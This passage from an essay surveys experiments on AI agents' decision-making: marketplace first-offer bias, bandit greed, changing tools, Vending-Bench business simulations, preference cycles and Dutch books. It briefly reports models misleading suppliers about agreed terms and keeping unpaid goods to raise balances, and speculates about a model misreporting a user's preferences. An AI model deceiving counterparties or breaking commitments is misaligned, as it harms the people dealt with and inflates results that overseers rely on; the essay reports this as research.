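Sometimes new actions arrive without a search, as when a shop adds products that its recommendation program may suggest. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, suppose that every action has a position in a hidden space, and that actions close together have similar effects. They compare the best policy using the actions available now with the best policy using every action that could ever appear. The shortfall is at most

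γ · ρ · ε · R / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward in one step, γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, ρ measures how quickly effects change with distance, and ε is the widest gap between neighbouring actions. If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, ε shrinks and the shortfall disappears.

The bound is small relative to the range of possible total rewards only for agents that heavily discount the future. If ρ and R are 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent's total reward can range from −10 to 10, and the shortfall is at most 0.9. If γ is instead 0.99, the total can range from −100 to 100, and the bound is 99.

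Chandak and colleagues split the agent's policy into two parts so that it can use new actions quickly. One part picks a point in the space, and the other finds an available action near that point. When new actions become available, only the second part has to change. They call ignoring the new actions "myopic", though in the terminology used for plans it is closed-minded.

Trained agents can apply past experience to new actions only if those actions resemble old ones. Learning to steer and row, for example, teaches a sailor nothing about plugging his ears with wax. Chandak and colleagues see very little hope of using past experience when new actions can be completely arbitrary.

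### Taking the first offer

Language models can recognize a new offer without any such space, because they can read its description. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models compare offers in a simulated market, where some models buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a certain dish and outdoor seating. An order that meets the whole request is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. The score is this value minus the price, and waiting does not lower it.

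The buyers included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. All the models tested for a bias towards the first proposal chose it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 was at the low end in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13%.

Accepting the first proposal resembles myopic choice. The buyers had contacted the sellers themselves, so they had reason to expect more replies and could have waited. If three restaurants each quote a random price between $8 and $12, the first quote averages $10 and the lowest averages $9, so a buyer that never waits pays about $1 more on average. But a buyer loses nothing by taking the first proposal when all are equally good, and Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses in their related test of whether the order of search results matters.

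Varying the number of search results gives better evidence of harm. When the buyers received 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the buyers contacted more businesses that were unsuitable and accepted their early proposals. A buyer that pays $10 for a meal without the required seating is $10 worse off than if it had bought nothing, either because it knowingly accepted a sure loss or because it failed to ask about the seating.

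Trained agents differ in how quickly they accept an offer. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents built on a large Gemini model typically closed a deal when the best buying and selling prices were still about $0.50 apart, while agents built on a large GPT model mostly waited until the difference had almost vanished. The opening offer also influenced traders on the other side, although the rules did not bind them to it.

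Training can change how an agent chooses among its options. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example in which three buyers opened with similar bids, between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller pursued the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached another whose budget was $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the seller began a similar negotiation by asking all three buyers for $34.99. One raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00, which revealed who could pay more. The untrained seller could have done the same, but it missed a possible gain because its rule was to pursue the highest opening bid.

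Agents can also be inconsistent within one negotiation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a model buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480. The paper attributes this to instability, not strategy. Returning to $480 is not a sure loss if the goods are worth more than that to the buyer, but a buyer that kept track of its offers would have had a reason to try $455 next.

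### Greedy choices

A bandit problem is a simpler test of whether an agent thinks ahead. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs and learns only what the chosen option pays. A greedy agent always picks the option that has paid best so far. Suppose one option pays $5 a round, and another pays either $8 or $1 every round, with equal chances. A greedy agent never tries the second option, because its expected payoff is $4.50. With ten rounds left, an agent that tries it once and then keeps the better option earns $4.50 + 9 · $6.50 = $63 on average, while the greedy agent gets $50.

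In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), GPT-4 behaved much like a greedy agent on an easy problem, but on a harder one its choices were neither greedy nor random. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports clearer failures in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some repeated the action they had taken most often, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter version avoided this but was greedy. The paper also describes a "knowing-doing gap", where a model can work out what a good strategy recommends but fail to follow it. More foresight would not help such a model, because it already has the right answer.

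These experiments don't show whether the model or its choice rule is at fault. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) separates the two by keeping the same language model and changing only how it plans. The model answers questions by moving through a network of linked facts. The experimenters placed "myopic traps" at the first step, where the most attractive link led to a poor region of the network. The model often fell into these traps when it scored one step at a time, but much less often when it simulated later steps before choosing. Agents that judged step by step usually left the best path within a few decisions and rarely returned to it.

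Here the agent missed gains because of its rule, and sophisticated choice recovered many of them. But the network was fixed and the agent could simulate it. Lookahead doesn't help in this way when a link appears only after the agent has moved.

### Tools that change during the work

An office agent often works through tools that other people can change, such as a program for finding train tickets. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) altered tools on 123 real servers and tested 12 language models. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse after the changes. In one task, the agent originally searched for all trains between two cities and got a perfect score. After the tool's description changed to include an instruction to look up station codes first, the agent searched only one pair of stations and missed trains from the others, and its score fell to 5.

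The agent missed a gain because of a forecasting error, in which it misjudged what the changed tool would return. It could read the new instructions before acting, so the error didn't come from a lack of notice or memory.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gives an agent several tools that do the same job, then changes which group of them is reliable partway through a session without telling the agent. A control session without the change isolates its effect. Some models settled on a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often didn't use the reliable group at all. The most capable models kept using it, but alongside the other groups.

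An agent that stays with its routine resembles a closed-minded planner, although the routine may be only a habit. Using several tools at once resembles hedging, which protects the agent against changes it cannot see but wastes effort. Instructions about how to choose tools substantially changed how some models behaved, so designers have at least some control over the agent's choice rule.

In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), access to a broader set of tools made agents more accurate but much more expensive to run. Methods that better preserved old skills sometimes adapted less well to new tasks. One agent, which stores what it has learned in a memory, finished adapting in 17.9 hours instead of 23.9 when it practised with only the tools each task needed, and its final performance was about the same.

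### A year in business

Simulated businesses test longer series of choices. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed badly in some runs. An agent might wrongly believe that an order had arrived, then pursue something irrelevant or abandon the business. The breakdowns usually came well after the model's memory was full, so the full memory did not directly cause them. The agent was mistaken about which choice point it had reached, which no choice rule can correct by itself.

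Andon Labs, which created the test, has since made it harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the new version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The model knows it must deal with suppliers, but not which problems will arise or when. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances for models that each started with $500. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

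| Model | Balance after one year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

These models avoided an overall loss on average, but they missed large gains. Results also vary between runs. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5's result with a margin of about $2,100 either way.

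An agent's final balance does not identify the rule it followed. A model that orders too little stock may be ignoring next month's sales, predicting them badly or forgetting last month's. *AutoVend* (2026) notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and that some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. In the original test and its successor, language models also write the suppliers' replies. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that this makes runs hard to reproduce. It is therefore also hard to replay one choice and see what would have followed.

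A high balance may also come from breaking commitments instead of planning well. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had agreed on, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

Real businesses have been harder for AI agents to run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite making no sales. It lost an average of $89 per business, including $65 spent on advertising. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

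An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have won. The agents lost money in the tree they faced, but these were not sure losses, because customers might have come. The agents put a value on sales beyond the point they could foresee, like the traveller who paid to join the travel club. Seventy-seven hours is also very little time to recover the cost of starting a business, so the result does not show that they valued those sales too highly.

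### Cycles, gaps and guaranteed profits

Researchers have also tested language models for the inconsistencies that money pumps exploit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. They posed each choice in a separate session and allowed only a one-word answer. Transitivity scores, where 1 means no violations, ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

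The models did worse when a third option appeared that was clearly inferior to one of the first two. The added option should not have changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original options, but scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The shifts seldom reversed a preference unless the model was close to indifferent. A trader might change a nearly indifferent model's choice by adding an offer that nobody would accept, just as the doubled stakes changed the choice of the delivery robot that minimized regret.

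Buchanan and Foster also measured how often a model named one of the listed options, which they call completeness. A model forced to answer A or B will look complete by this measure even if it has a preferential gap.

Where cycles do appear, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model contains several rankings, each transitive, and that their combination produces the cycle. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings at random before each choice:

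- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

Each trade in the standard money pump, from A to C, C to B and B to A−, agrees with two of the three rankings. The model therefore accepts all three trades with probability 8/27, or about 30%. If it drew a ranking once and used it throughout, it would never accept all three. On this account, the loss comes partly from a lack of memory, and an agent could avoid it by recording which ranking it had used and reusing it.

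A model might also remove cycles in its preferences after detecting them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test in which a model makes pairwise choices between resources in a card game, then decides whether to change its preferences to eliminate each cycle found. The test elicits the model's preferences but does not put it through a money pump.

Gaps raise a different problem when a model acts for someone else. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), leading models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences settle a choice and when they leave it open. If Kay asked such a model to handle her friend's offers, it might swap her seven days for the course and report that she preferred the course. Whether she then lost a day would depend on how the model treated the next offer, which the study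 did not examine.

The clearest evidence that trained agents may be open to a sure loss comes from the probabilities they state. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely various movements in share prices were, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. It ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the profit tenfold.

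In one case, a model assigned a 40.00% chance to a small fall in a price and a 38.33% chance to a small rise, but an 81.67% chance to one or the other happening. Suppose it traded a ticket on each of these three events, paying $100 if the event happened and priced at the model's probability. It would sell the first two tickets for a total of $78.33 and buy the third for $81.67. If the price moved slightly in either direction, the model would receive $100 on the third ticket and pay out $100 on one of the others. If not, no ticket would pay. The model would lose $3.34 in every case.

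Each trade would look fair to a myopic agent, and a trader could add ten cents to each to make it attractive and still keep $3.04. But Andrews and Sarkar calculated these losses without offering the models any bets. The sessions were also separate, so a model had no access to its earlier answers, and the results do not show whether it would have noticed that the first two probabilities add up to 78.33%.

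### An experiment still to run

None of these experiments gave an agent, over a long deployment, a series of unannounced offers that were individually attractive but together certain to leave it worse off. The marketplaces tested single purchases, the business simulations did not include such a series, and the consistency tests did not carry out the trades. None tested whether an agent with preferential gaps would follow a memory rule when offered a worse version of something it had given up.

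Experimenters could use the three tickets for such a test. An agent that manages investments for a year might receive the first offer in January, the second in May and the third in September, among hundreds of ordinary offers. The experimenters could tell some agents about the three offers in advance but not others, and give half the agents in each group a record of their own earlier trades.

If giving the agent the record eliminated the loss, forgetting would be the likely cause. If announcing the offers eliminated it, the agent had lacked foresight. An agent that lost money even with both would have a fault in its probabilities or its choice rule. The experimenters would also need to include ordinary offers worth accepting, since an agent could otherwise pass the test by refusing everything. They should also include a series like the Upfront Money Pump, in which an agent with circular preferences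 does worse when it knows what is coming.
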